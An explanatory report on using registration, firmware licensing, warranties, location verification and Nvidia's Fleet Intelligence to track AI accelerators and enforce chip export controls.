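# Tying drivers, firmware updates and vendor support to registered AI accelerators

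## What an AI accelerator needs from its maker after it is sold

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the best known, such as the H100 and the newer B200, come from the American company Nvidia. Buyers pay for the hardware once, but they need other things from the maker for years, including spare parts and the low-level software the chip needs to start. A maker could reserve these for customers who register their chips. Whether many owners would then register depends on how much they value these services and how easily they can get them elsewhere.

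### Registration and attestation

Registering a chip means entering its identity, its owner and usually its location in a record that its maker or a regulator keeps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a system in which owners and data-centre operators tell a central regulator which chips they hold and where, and every sale requires a new entry. The paper rates this as feasible within a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) would track each chip from manufacture to destruction, much as inspectors account for nuclear material.

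Export control is the main reason for wanting such a record. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country. In one case it cites, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. This lack of information also burdens honest buyers, because controls that cannot distinguish between users have to cover all of them. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises the wider concern that governments which lose track of AI hardware also lose the option of restraining AI development later. Unregistered chips weaken any register. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes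 how an evader could add older, unregistered chips to a training run on newer, tracked ones and pass a regulatory threshold unnoticed. A regulator would therefore want the owners of existing chips to register them, and those owners would want a reason to do so.

An owner registers a chip by typing in its serial number, which can be copied from a photograph. Registration alone therefore proves neither that the owner has the chip nor that it is at the stated address. Attestation supplements registration with a cryptographically signed report that proves the chip's identity and the firmware it runs. Nvidia, for example, stores a private key in each switch of its GB200 systems, and copying that key would require breaking into the hardware. The switch signs measurements of its own state with the key, and an outsider can check the signature through a chain of certificates leading back to Nvidia.

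### One server, from delivery to retirement

Nvidia already ties support to registration, for commercial reasons, on servers like the DGX B200, which it sells under its own name with eight B200 GPUs inside. The buyer receives an email with a certificate of entitlement and instructions for registering. According to Nvidia's *Quickstart and Basic Operation*, registration gives the buyer access to the support portal, technical help and software updates. The same guide requires installation by Nvidia's engineers or a partner firm, or the buyer loses the hardware warranty. Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023) requires the buyer to purchase support with the machine, but Nvidia doesn't have to provide it until the buyer has registered. The initial support term is three years, according to Nvidia's datasheet of March 2026.

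Each time a server starts, its GPUs must load firmware, the low-level software a chip needs before it can do any work. The Linux kernel document *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the sequence for Nvidia's H100 and B200 generations. A small security processor starts first, from code fixed permanently in the chip. The driver then sends it the memory address of a firmware image, along with a hash (a short fingerprint of the file), a public key and a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor runs that firmware, which verifies and loads the larger program that manages the GPU. Firmware that carries its maker's signature is called signed firmware. The check keeps outsiders from running firmware they wrote themselves, but it does much less to control who uses Nvidia's, because the signature identifies the maker of the file and not the owner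 of the chip. As far as the documented sequence goes, a copy of the file will start a smuggled B200 as readily as a registered one.

The driver is the software that lets an operating system control the GPU. CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, runs on top of it and includes the compilers and libraries that developers use to write programs for Nvidia's chips. Both are free downloads. Nvidia's public page for the data-centre driver lists H100, H200 and A100 models. According to Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*, the CUDA Toolkit is available on its own or bundled with a driver. Nvidia maintains some driver versions for one year and others for three. Its *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* lists June 2028 as the end of support for version 580, a long-term version.

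Nvidia charges for some of its software. It licenses its AI Enterprise suite per GPU, and buyers of B200-generation DGX systems pay for it separately, although it was included with the previous generation. Certain cards, such as the PCIe plug-in version of the H100, include a five-year subscription, which the owner activates by registering the GPU's serial number with Nvidia. Base Command Manager, a program for running a cluster, is free without support for up to eight accelerators per system. Nvidia ties each licence file for Unified Fabric Manager, which manages the network between servers, to the hardware address of one machine. A customer who replaces that machine can generate a new file only twice before having to contact Nvidia.

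An AI accelerator needs security fixes after it is sold. When Nvidia fixed several flaws in May 2026, users got the new drivers from the public download page or a licensing portal, depending on the product, as TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reported. Access to firmware fixes is more restricted. For the H100 and H200 versions of the DGX, Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates* directs owners to the enterprise support portal for both the files and the tool that installs them, and access to the portal comes with the purchase of a support entitlement. The server's seller sets these restrictions, so they can differ for the same GPU in another company's server. Dell's *PowerEdge* instructions direct H100 owners to search Dell's support site by GPU model. In *Looking for NVIDIA DGX A100 System Firmware Update utility*, a thread on Nvidia's developer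 forum, a user with A100s in a Dell server asked whether an enterprise account was necessary and was told to find out first which company's server it was.

When hardware fails, Nvidia customers on the higher support tier get a first response within an hour if the fault has halted their business, and those on the standard tier get one within four working hours. A return begins only after an Nvidia engineer has confirmed the customer's entitlement and diagnosed the fault, and a replacement normally ships by the next business day. Nvidia lets DGX B200 owners swap power supplies, fans, drives, memory modules and some other parts themselves, using only replacements that it supplies. These parts do not include GPUs. For Lenovo's own servers, its *Install Rear B200 GPU* requires a trained technician and a special service kit. If the GPU is in another company's server, Nvidia will help find the fault,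 but its *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025) direct the customer to the server's maker for the new part.

Those 2025 terms look much like a small private chip registry. Customers must register the installation address where applicable, keep accurate inventories and submit to a yearly count, and Nvidia may audit them on site. Support ends when the product is transferred to a new owner. Customers who let support lapse must pay for the missed period as well as the new one to restore it.

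Nvidia phases out support for old GPUs slowly. Version 13.0 of the CUDA Toolkit can no longer build new programs for Volta and two older GPU generations, but Nvidia promised driver support for them into 2028, and existing programs still run. An owner whom Nvidia cut off from updates today would reach a similar position sooner, with a chip that still works but software that gradually becomes outdated.

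### Files, and things that are not files

| Service | What a DGX owner needs today | Can a copy serve another owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and its security fixes | Nothing; public download | Yes |
| CUDA Toolkit and libraries | Nothing; public download | Yes |
| Firmware updates | Portal account and support entitlement | Yes, on the same model |
| Paid enterprise software | Subscription; on some cards a serial number | The files, yes; a licence for one device, no |
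| Engineers' help | Registration and an active contract | Written advice, yes; an engineer's time, no |
| Replacement parts and labour | Registration and an active entitlement | No |

One registered customer can download a file and pass it to everyone else, and Nvidia cannot recall it. Signing firmware even helps the grey market (trade outside the maker's authorised channels, whether or not it is illegal where it happens), because a buyer who gets firmware from a stranger can rely on the chip to reject a doctored copy. Parts and labour cannot be shared this way, because a replacement GPU can go to only one owner and a technician can work in only one data centre at a time.

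Approvals signed for a single device are files, but they belong in the same group as parts. Anyone can copy the Unified Fabric Manager licence, for example, but it is meant for a machine with one particular address. A maker can therefore move some of its software out of the copyable group by making it require such an approval. This takes engineering, and its effectiveness depends on how well the approval is checked.

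### Where a condition can attach

A maker can require registration when it sells a chip or grants a company partner status, when a user downloads software for the chip, when the chip starts up, and when the maker repairs it.

Conditions of sale are the easiest to write. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out accelerators) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence tool, citing "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described monitoring as a condition of official partner status. Such conditions work on firms that expect to buy again, but the Malaysian shell company in the CNAS case would presumably have signed any terms the reseller set.

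Making downloads conditional on registration costs little more, because the portal and its accounts already exist. Its weakness is that a single registered customer could leak the files. It would also mean closing public pages that many ordinary developers use.

Start-up is the most forceful of the four. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a security module that would block a chip from operating unless its firmware was current and, where required, it held a valid operating licence. The licence would be a key specific to that chip, which the maker or a regulator would renew periodically. The report suggests that firmware updates could bring early versions of the module to exported chips, and estimates that hardware able to withstand serious tampering would take 18 months to four years to develop. Owners of chips already in use can decline the update that introduces the check.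 Rollback protection, a one-way counter in the chip that stops it from returning to older firmware, helps only once the owner has installed the new version. An owner who is refused a repair can keep using a working chip for as long as it lasts, but a failed start-up check stops the chip from operating at all. An error in the licensing system could do that to a customer who had registered properly.

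Checking registration when a unit is returned for repair adds almost no work, because an engineer already looks up the entitlement before accepting a return, and the faulty unit usually carries a serial number. But the condition affects only owners whose hardware fails, and outside Nvidia's own servers it would need the cooperation of companies such as Dell and Lenovo, which handle the replacement.

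### When a tie persuades an owner

All of this reduces to a comparison that an owner could make on the day of purchase. Let S be the service value: what the owner expects to lose over the chip's life without the vendor's services, as a share of the purchase price. Let r be the recovered share, the part of S that an unregistered owner can get from other sources. Let c be the cost of being registered, again as a share of the price. A registered owner keeps all the services and bears the cost, which comes to S − c. An unregistered owner keeps r × S. Registering is the better choice when S − c is greater than r × S, or, rearranged, when

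(1 − r) × S > c

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and its maker reserves every service for registered owners.

| Service (invented figures) | S | r | (1 − r) × S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, CUDA and firmware | 15% | 0.95 | 0.75% |
| Engineers' help | 5% | 0.50 | 2.50% |
| Parts and repair | 10% | 0.40 | 6.00% |
| All together | 30% | 0.69 | 9.25% |

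The owner registers if doing so costs less than 9.25% of the price, which is $2,775 a chip or $22,200 for a server of eight. Software makes up half of the service value here and contributes almost nothing to the pressure, because copies are easy to come by. If the maker left its drivers on a public page, r for them would be 1 and they would contribute nothing at all. Now suppose that a start-up check made copied software mostly useless on unregistered chips, so that r for the software fell to 0.20. Its contribution would rise to 12%, and the total to 20.5%, or $6,150 a chip. (Adding the rows up like this assumes that the services are independent, which is a simplification: an engineer may refuse to look at a fault until the owner has updated the firmware.)

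The cost of registering, c, stays a variable because it differs so much between owners. For a university, it may be an afternoon of forms. It is higher for a company that dislikes telling a supplier or a government where its machines are. Someone holding smuggled chips might lose them by registering and could also face prosecution, so c exceeds the full price of the hardware, and no offer of drivers and spare parts will persuade them to register. But if the tie makes unregistered chips worth 9.25% less to the people who run them, buyers have reason to pay smugglers less for them.

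## The proposal to make a warranty depend on a firmware update

A start-up check would put more pressure on owners than any other tie, but someone must first install it on chips that owners already have. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, James Petrie (2024) described a check simple enough to deliver as a firmware update, and suggested that owners might have to install it to keep their warranty. The design is a form of offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a digital licence from a regulator. The owner can transfer the licence to the chip as a small file, so the chip needs no internet connection.

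### How a chip uses up a licence

Each licence names one chip, has its own number and grants an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs it with a private key. Petrie's sample licence grants 10^15 cycles, which would last just under six days on a chip that ticks two billion times a second. Clock cycles are a crude measure because they show how long a chip has run, not what it computed. But every AI chip can count them, and they are precise enough for a scheme that only switches chips on or off.

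Once the chip has started and verified its firmware, it goes through these steps:

1. It looks in its memory for a licence whose device ID matches its own.
2. It compares the licence ID with the highest one it has used so far, and rejects the licence unless the new number is larger. It also rejects an allowance that makes no sense, such as a negative one.
3. It checks the signature against the regulator's public key. That key is part of the firmware, which the chip's maker has signed, so the owner cannot substitute another.
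4. If the licence passes, the chip records the ID as used, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down.
5. At zero it halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no computing until the owner supplies one.

The regulator stops a chip by issuing no more licences for it. Petrie expects approved owners to notice little of the licensing process, because software could handle most of the requests, although switching a chip off wipes out whatever is left of its current licence. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent. Its customers buy licences that unlock certain functions of chips they already own, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes.

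### What the chip must already have

The owner has physical possession of the chip and may want to defeat the check, most simply by loading firmware that lacks it. Requiring signed firmware stops the owner from loading a version they wrote themselves, but the maker's earlier releases also lack the check and have valid signatures. The design therefore needs rollback protection. Once the owner has installed the update and raised the minimum version in the one-way counter, the chip rejects anything older.

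The counter does not protect against a security hole in a newer signed release, because any chip whose counter still permits that release can go on running it. The maker then has to fix the hole, raise the minimum version the counter allows and get owners to update again. Licensing should help with these later updates. In a December 2024 working paper, CNAS expects offline licensing to force owners to keep updating, presumably because a regulator could withhold licences from chips on old firmware. If so, a warranty or other inducement would have to persuade most owners only once.

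The chip must also store a record of which licences it has used, in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. With ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the contents before using a licence and restore the copy afterwards, and the chip would accept the same licence again. Signing the record would not prevent this, because the restored copy would still have a valid signature. Petrie's safer option is another one-way counter. O'Gara and colleagues explain that a chip can keep such a count in fuses, burning one for each licence.

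However, Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits in this kind of memory. At one fuse per licence, 100 fuses would last about 19 months of continuous use on the six-day sample licence. To last five years, each licence would have to cover at least 18 days, or two months if the chip had only 30 fuses. Each restart also throws away the rest of a licence and uses another fuse. Longer licences mean a longer wait before a regulator's refusal takes effect. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes that the chip produce a fresh random request each time it starts, for the regulator to sign and return. This needs no record of old licences, but the chip would depend on the regulator's reply at every restart.

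Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100 lists firmware verification and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the H100 also has secure memory, since it must store the minimum version number somewhere, but Nvidia has not published how much of that memory is free. The paper's rough estimate is three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. This is probably less work than Nvidia's 2021 restriction on cryptocurrency mining, because the firmware would not have to distinguish between kinds of computation.

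None of this would stop a well-equipped attacker who opens up the hardware, but Petrie hopes such attacks would be expensive and hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. A follow-up, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), accepts that a sophisticated attacker might defeat firmware at a single weak point, and proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, each of which would check for authorisation. Only future chips could have these blocks, so Petrie's firmware approach is the one that might work for accelerators already in data centres.

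### What a warranty can do

New chips can leave the factory with the licensing firmware installed and the counter raised. Owners of older chips would have to install it themselves, and its only effect for them would be to let someone else disable their chips. Petrie would prefer that a government compel the update. Where that is impossible, the paper suggests two inducements, in one sentence each. Owners might have to update to keep easier approval for future chip purchases or to keep their warranty.

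The warranty is the weaker of the two, partly because it runs out. PNY, which sells Nvidia hardware, covers GPU servers and professional graphics cards for three years. Supermicro gives its GPU systems three years of labour but only one year of parts. An H100 bought in the summer of 2023 on three-year terms is already out of warranty, and warranties on newer chips would keep running down while the maker wrote and tested the firmware. Nvidia's own DGX servers are an exception, because under PNY's terms their warranty lasts as long as the support contract. According to Nvidia's *References and Guidelines*, the company typically services its own-brand products for five years after it stops selling them, so a firmware condition on the DGX warranty could last much longer.

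Losing the warranty would matter little to an owner with spare chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the owner of 2,000 chips would replace nine a year, or 27 over a three-year warranty, and could cover this by buying 1.35% more chips. The owner of a single eight-GPU server can't spread the risk this way. That owner has about a one-in-ten chance of losing a GPU within three years, and the failure would take out at least an eighth of the machine. The condition would therefore affect small owners most, although regulators are most concerned about large clusters.

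The 1.35% failure rate comes from one research centre, whose chips may not be typical, and chips that train models around the clock could fail more often. Still, at that rate the warranty is worth little compared with what an owner might lose by installing the update. If an owner sees a 2% chance that a regulator will soon refuse licences, for whatever reason, and leave the chips useless, then on these numbers the owner would do better to give up the warranty.

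Many owners have no warranty to lose by refusing a firmware update. Supermicro's *Limited Warranty* covers only original purchasers who are the company's direct customers or distributors. It excludes anyone who bought a server third-hand or from a smuggler, and those are the owners an export regulator would most like to reach. The condition would also have to appear in many companies' contracts, because no single warranty covers all the hardware. Under GIGABYTE's *Enterprise Products Warranty Information*, for example, GPUs inside a Gigabyte server are subject to the original manufacturer's terms or those of the purchase order. For warranties already in force, the law would have to let sellers add the condition.

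Petrie does not say when the maker would check. If it looked only at the faulty unit, an owner would have no reason to update anything until a chip broke, and a dead GPU may be unable to report what firmware it was running. The maker would have to ask for proof in advance, and for all of the owner's chips. (Each repair would at least put one more licensed chip into service, because the replacement would come with the new firmware.)

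An owner who declines the update can keep using the old firmware, which has no licence check or expiry date. The owner would have to go without the security fixes in later releases, since those would include the licence check too, but nothing in Petrie's design can restrict a chip that has never installed the new firmware.

### Approval for the next purchase

The other incentive is stronger for owners who plan to buy more chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, handles some applications with a "presumption of approval", meaning it expects to grant them unless it finds a reason not to. Petrie would let owners keep that status only if they had updated their chips. A cloud company in the United Arab Emirates that planned to double in size would have far more at stake in its next order than in its existing warranty, and the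 pressure would continue as long as it wanted American chips.

The threat of losing favourable export status would not work everywhere. According to the CNAS working paper, the rules BIS tightened in October 2023 applied a presumption of denial to countries under a US arms embargo, so an owner in China had no favourable status to lose. An American company buying chips for use at home needs no export licence. The threat would also do little to deter an owner who already has enough chips, or one who buys through a shell company and can set up another.

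### Proof that the old firmware is gone

Both inducements depend on knowing who has updated, which attestation can prove. If an attestation report gave only the firmware version, an owner could install the update, send the report and then go back to the earlier firmware. Including the value of the one-way counter would prove that the chip can no longer run the old version. Petrie was unsure whether existing reports included that value and suggested adding it if they did not. The same report could show which licences the chip had used, so that a regulator could refuse new ones to an owner who was stockpiling them.

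Labels give inspectors weaker evidence than a signed report from the chip. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accused three men affiliated with Supermicro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers bearing manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment that had already left. A replica has no private key, so it could not have signed a report. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming with attestation from a powered-on chip.

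Attestation gives no information about a chip whose owner never sends a report. To notice missing reports, a regulator needs a register of the chips for which reports are due, but the update was supposed to help fill that register.

### What other proposals offer the owner

The CNAS report *Secure, Governable Chips* proposes linking its early, firmware-based operating licence to the terms of an export licence, as an extra precaution for shipments already planned to places with a high risk of diversion. Buyers would have to accept the firmware to get the chips, so they would not need a reward for doing so. This would do little about chips exported earlier without such terms.

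CNAS recommends rewarding chip companies through "advance export market commitments", in which the government would promise them access to foreign markets if they built specified security features into their products. It could promise, for example, not to extend controls to new countries. The December working paper applies the idea to individual chips. Exports to countries such as Vietnam would have a presumption of approval if the chip could verify its location securely, and a presumption of denial if it could not. This gives Nvidia a reason to write the firmware, but the owner of an older chip has no reason to install it unless Nvidia adds an incentive such as Petrie's warranty condition.

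Avellar and Grunewald would use a firmware update to check where chips are, without controlling whether they run. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of a server in Osaka. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a one-way delay of 4.665 milliseconds, typical for Tokyo, means the chip is within 933 kilometres of the server and can't be in China. A delay of 24.24 milliseconds, typical for Shanghai, means the chip could be up to 4,848 kilometres away, which doesn't rule out China. IAPS thought the security modules in existing Nvidia and AMD chips could probably support this through an update. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost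 under $1 million and the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

Such an update is less of a burden on an owner than Petrie's, because the chip keeps working whatever the location check finds. An honest owner might welcome an easy way to prove that its chips have not moved. But Avellar and Grunewald propose no reward for installing the update. In their plan, the maker releases the firmware and BIS asks exporters or owners to run the check from time to time. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed in March 2026, would also require location checks on exported chips rather than reward owners for them.

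They also describe a check that works on chips with any firmware. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, perhaps lending them replacements. An owner who had refused every update would still have to produce the chip or face an investigation.

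## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the partner status tied to it

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is already in operation, unlike Petrie's licences and the location checks that Avellar and Grunewald describe, which are still proposals. The service records which GPUs an owner has, roughly where they are and, for newer models, whether they are genuine. The owner installs a small program, called the agent, on each server, and it sends data to an online service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence as an optional way to keep GPUs healthy, but less than a year later it announced that cloud providers outside the United States would have to use it.

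### From an option to a requirement

In an earlier blog post, Nvidia had opposed building kill switches into GPUs but accepted optional software that the user controls. The first version of Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, was consistent with that position. Customers could choose whether to install it, and it could read data from a GPU but not change how the GPU worked. The announcement was about power use, overheating and failing parts, but Nvidia also confirmed to the technology site Wccftech that the software could indicate the country in which a chip was operating.

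Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence to everyone, free of charge, in May 2026. It had earlier run an early-access programme for what appears to be the same service under the name GPU Health.

The first reported condition came six months later, on 6 November, when Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in Southeast Asia now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The department wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in third countries instead of importing them. According to Martin, the rule requires companies to get a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion.

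Two weeks later, on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It also said it was applying the remote-access rule worldwide. Nvidia gave no start date, did not list the GPU models covered and did not say what would happen to a company that refused, as Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) pointed out.

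Bloomberg called the announcement a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Nvidia's account of smuggling had also changed. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (quoted in Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he presented Fleet Intelligence as a tool for detecting and preventing smuggling but conceded that no company can stop it alone.

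### How a GPU proves what it is

To enroll a server, the owner installs the agent, creates a token that links the server to the owner's account, and runs one command, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. The server appears on the owner's dashboard within about five minutes. From then on, the agent reports the server's hardware and performance.

Most of this information is only what software on the owner's server reports. Attestation is stronger because the GPU signs the report itself. In its post on the May release, Nvidia describes the following sequence:

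1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its current state, which Nvidia calls evidence.
2. The GPU signs the evidence. Certificates on the device connect that signature to Nvidia's root of trust, the starting point from which others can verify it.
3. The agent sends the signed evidence over a secure channel to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
4. That service compares the measurements with the values it expects. Nvidia produces these reference values whenever it builds a new version of the GPU's start-up firmware.
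5. The service returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence, which shows the result on the owner's dashboard.

The check runs once a day, or whenever the owner asks for it. During enrolment the agent also receives an address for obtaining a nonce, a random number used once. Nvidia's *Usage* page does not explain the nonce's purpose, but in attestation a nonce normally goes into the signed evidence so that an owner cannot resubmit an old report. Petrie's random request at each restart works on the same principle.

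A pass means that a genuine Nvidia GPU with unaltered firmware answered the request. But it doesn't show where the GPU is, who owns it or who is renting it. A smuggled B200 in Shenzhen, connected to the internet through an enrolled account, should pass as easily as one in Oslo.

Nvidia performs the comparison itself, so an outside auditor has to trust Nvidia's verdict. At first, owners could download their inventory only as a spreadsheet file, which anyone can edit. Version 1.5 added a PDF that Nvidia signs with its own certificate, according to the *Fleet Intelligence* release notes for that version. The signature lets an auditor tell whether someone has altered the PDF, but the data inside is only as reliable as what the agent sent. According to the same notes, the service showed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs until version 1.3, an error that matters more in a registry than on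 a maintenance dashboard.

### How the service estimates a location

Fleet Intelligence has two kinds of information about where a GPU is. One is a "compute zone", such as a data centre, state or country, which the operator can enter when enrolling a server. According to Nvidia, entering a new value later overwrites the old one, and entering an empty value erases it. The compute zone is useful for sorting machines, but it is self-reported and doesn't prove where they are.

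The other is an estimate. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses data from the server and the delay in its communications. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* similarly reports that Nvidia relies on network data and system settings rather than GPS. GPS signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Nvidia's release notes mention fields for the location of a machine and of its compute zone, but do not explain how the service fills them in.

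The delay method is the one in the Osaka example, where a quick reply proves that a chip cannot be far away. Voltgrid News reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. A signal in optical fibre covers that distance in 0.16 milliseconds. One extra millisecond in the round trip, perhaps from a busy router, would add 100 kilometres to the possible distance. Accuracy near 20 miles therefore requires a trusted server close to the data centre and a fast connection between them. According to Transformer, IAPS thought that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 such servers.

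Even a rough location estimate can be useful for export control. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen, so the two would be easy to distinguish even with an error of 100 or 500 kilometres. Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru are harder to distinguish because only a narrow strait separates them. A check this coarse also cannot detect whether the owner has moved GPUs from the building where an inspector last saw them to another one nearby.

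Deliberate deception is a bigger problem than imprecision. A delay check is hard to fool if the GPU itself signs the reply. If software on the server replies instead, a computer in a permitted country could answer on behalf of GPUs somewhere else. Server settings and network addresses are even easier to fake because the owner controls both. Nvidia's documentation does not make clear which kind of reply Fleet Intelligence times. According to Voltgrid News, Tech Times warned that adversaries with enough resources could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

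### What the service cannot see

Attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on Nvidia's two latest generations of data-centre GPU, Blackwell (which includes the B200) and Vera Rubin. Owners can enrol H100s and H200s, from the older Hopper generation, but Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide says the service monitors them without attestation. Nvidia later added the A100 and some other older models, also without attestation. For all these older models, an auditor depends on what the agent reports. The agent is open source, so in principle an owner could modify a copy to report H100s that had already left the country.

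The limit seems to come from the service, not the Hopper chips. Transformer reports a successful demonstration of delay-based location checks on H100s, and quotes Petrie as saying that Nvidia's documentation shows the processors already contain the necessary key. Nvidia could presumably extend attestation to Hopper.

An owner also decides which servers to enrol. The agent is installed on each machine separately, so a company with 1,000 servers could install it on only 900. To notice the gap, Nvidia would have to compare the enrolled serial numbers with its sales records, including sales made by companies such as Dell and Supermicro. Nvidia did not mention this comparison in its announcement, but said it would keep visiting customer sites after shipment.

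An owner can leave the service as easily as join it. One command removes the agent's credentials, after which the agent sends nothing more and the GPU works exactly as before. Nvidia lists retiring a machine as one of the ordinary reasons to use the command, so a smuggled server would look much like a scrapped one on the dashboard. According to the Nvidia release notes, the service records when each machine last reported and charts the share of machines online over the past ten days. If the owner has set it to remove machines that stay offline, they still appear in the inventory reports. Somebody at Nvidia or BIS could use these records to ask where missing servers went, but only within the period for which the service keeps its data, which is 365 days unless the owner changes it.

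Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It has not published the total number in use, so outsiders cannot reliably calculate the share covered. If between one million and five million of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs were in use, the share would be between 10% and 2%. A single large operator may have more GPUs than Fleet Intelligence covers, since Nvidia said in May that it ran hundreds of thousands in its own cloud service, DGX Cloud. The new requirement should raise the share, but it applies only to neoclouds outside the United States. It would not apply to an importer that presented itself as a manufacturer or a research institute.

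A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A neocloud in Malaysia could keep every GPU in its declared data centre, pass every check and rent them all to a company in Beijing. The remote-access rule addresses this problem, and checking who the customers are requires evidence that a GPU can't sign.

### What enrolment offers an owner

Fleet Intelligence is useful to an honest operator of a large cluster. It warns of overheating, memory errors and failing connections, suggests what to do about them, and can send alerts by email or Slack. Nvidia has added a check of each server against the company's list of known security flaws. Official cloud partners also get some features that ordinary customers don't, such as a page that groups related GPU errors and recommends actions for the provider and its tenants. Chuan Li, chief scientific officer of the cloud company Lambda, said in Nvidia's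 post that the alerts caught both failures and early warning signs.

Much of this is available without enrolling, however:

| What enrolment provides | How much an owner can get without it |
|---|---|
| Temperatures, errors and health checks for each server | Nearly all; the agent also works offline |
| A single dashboard and alerts for a whole fleet | Most, if the owner's engineers build it |
| Warnings about known security flaws | Most, by following Nvidia's public notices |
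| A daily attestation result in the fleet's records | None through Fleet Intelligence |
| An inventory report signed by Nvidia | None |
| Official partner status in Southeast Asia, as reported | None |

The agent can write its data to files on a machine that has no network connection, and Nvidia explains how to feed its measurements into Prometheus, a widely used monitoring program. Nvidia's older diagnostic tool, Data Center GPU Manager, also remains available. TechSpot notes that the older tool has no central display and usually takes some work to connect to other systems, so an owner that doesn't enrol needs more of its engineers' time. The recovered share r in the earlier formula is still high for monitoring, so monitoring alone creates little pressure to enrol.

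The items an owner can't get elsewhere all provide proof or status. A signed inventory report is useful to a neocloud that expects a BIS audit or wants to convince a lender that its collateral exists, but it has no value to an owner who would never show it to anyone.

Enrolment places little burden on an honest owner. Nvidia does not charge for the service, and according to its documentation the agent should need less than 500 megabytes of memory and under 1% of the server's processor capacity. An owner worried about sabotage can read the agent's code and confirm that it only collects data.

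The owner gives up some privacy. Nvidia learns how many GPUs a neocloud has and how busy they are, and Nvidia also runs its own cloud. Some foreign customers may dislike an American supplier holding such records for American auditors. Transformer reported in 2025 that Nvidia feared losing the trust of overseas customers over chip tracking, and that industry groups had called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act burdensome. A buyer who objects strongly enough could turn to Chinese accelerators, although those were well behind Nvidia's at the time.

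### Drivers, CUDA and firmware

Nvidia does not appear to withhold any driver, CUDA release or firmware from unenrolled GPUs. The installation order is good evidence for this. According to Nvidia, a server must have a working data-centre driver before the owner installs the agent. The owner then adds Nvidia's public CUDA repository, using commands that contain no password or account details, and downloads the agent. Enrolment comes last, so the owner has the driver and access to CUDA before Nvidia has any record of the machine in Fleet Intelligence.

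DGX owners still need a support entitlement to get firmware, a requirement that predates Fleet Intelligence. The service can show an owner that a server's firmware is old or that its driver has a known flaw, but it cannot install the fix because its agent only reads data. The owner has to obtain the new version through the usual channels.

Nvidia already has an attestation result for every enrolled B200 and could require a pass before a customer can download the next firmware release. Enrolled customers could still leak the file, and Nvidia has not announced any such plan. For now, owners who don't enroll lose no software, so any pressure the requirement creates must come from something other than access to software.

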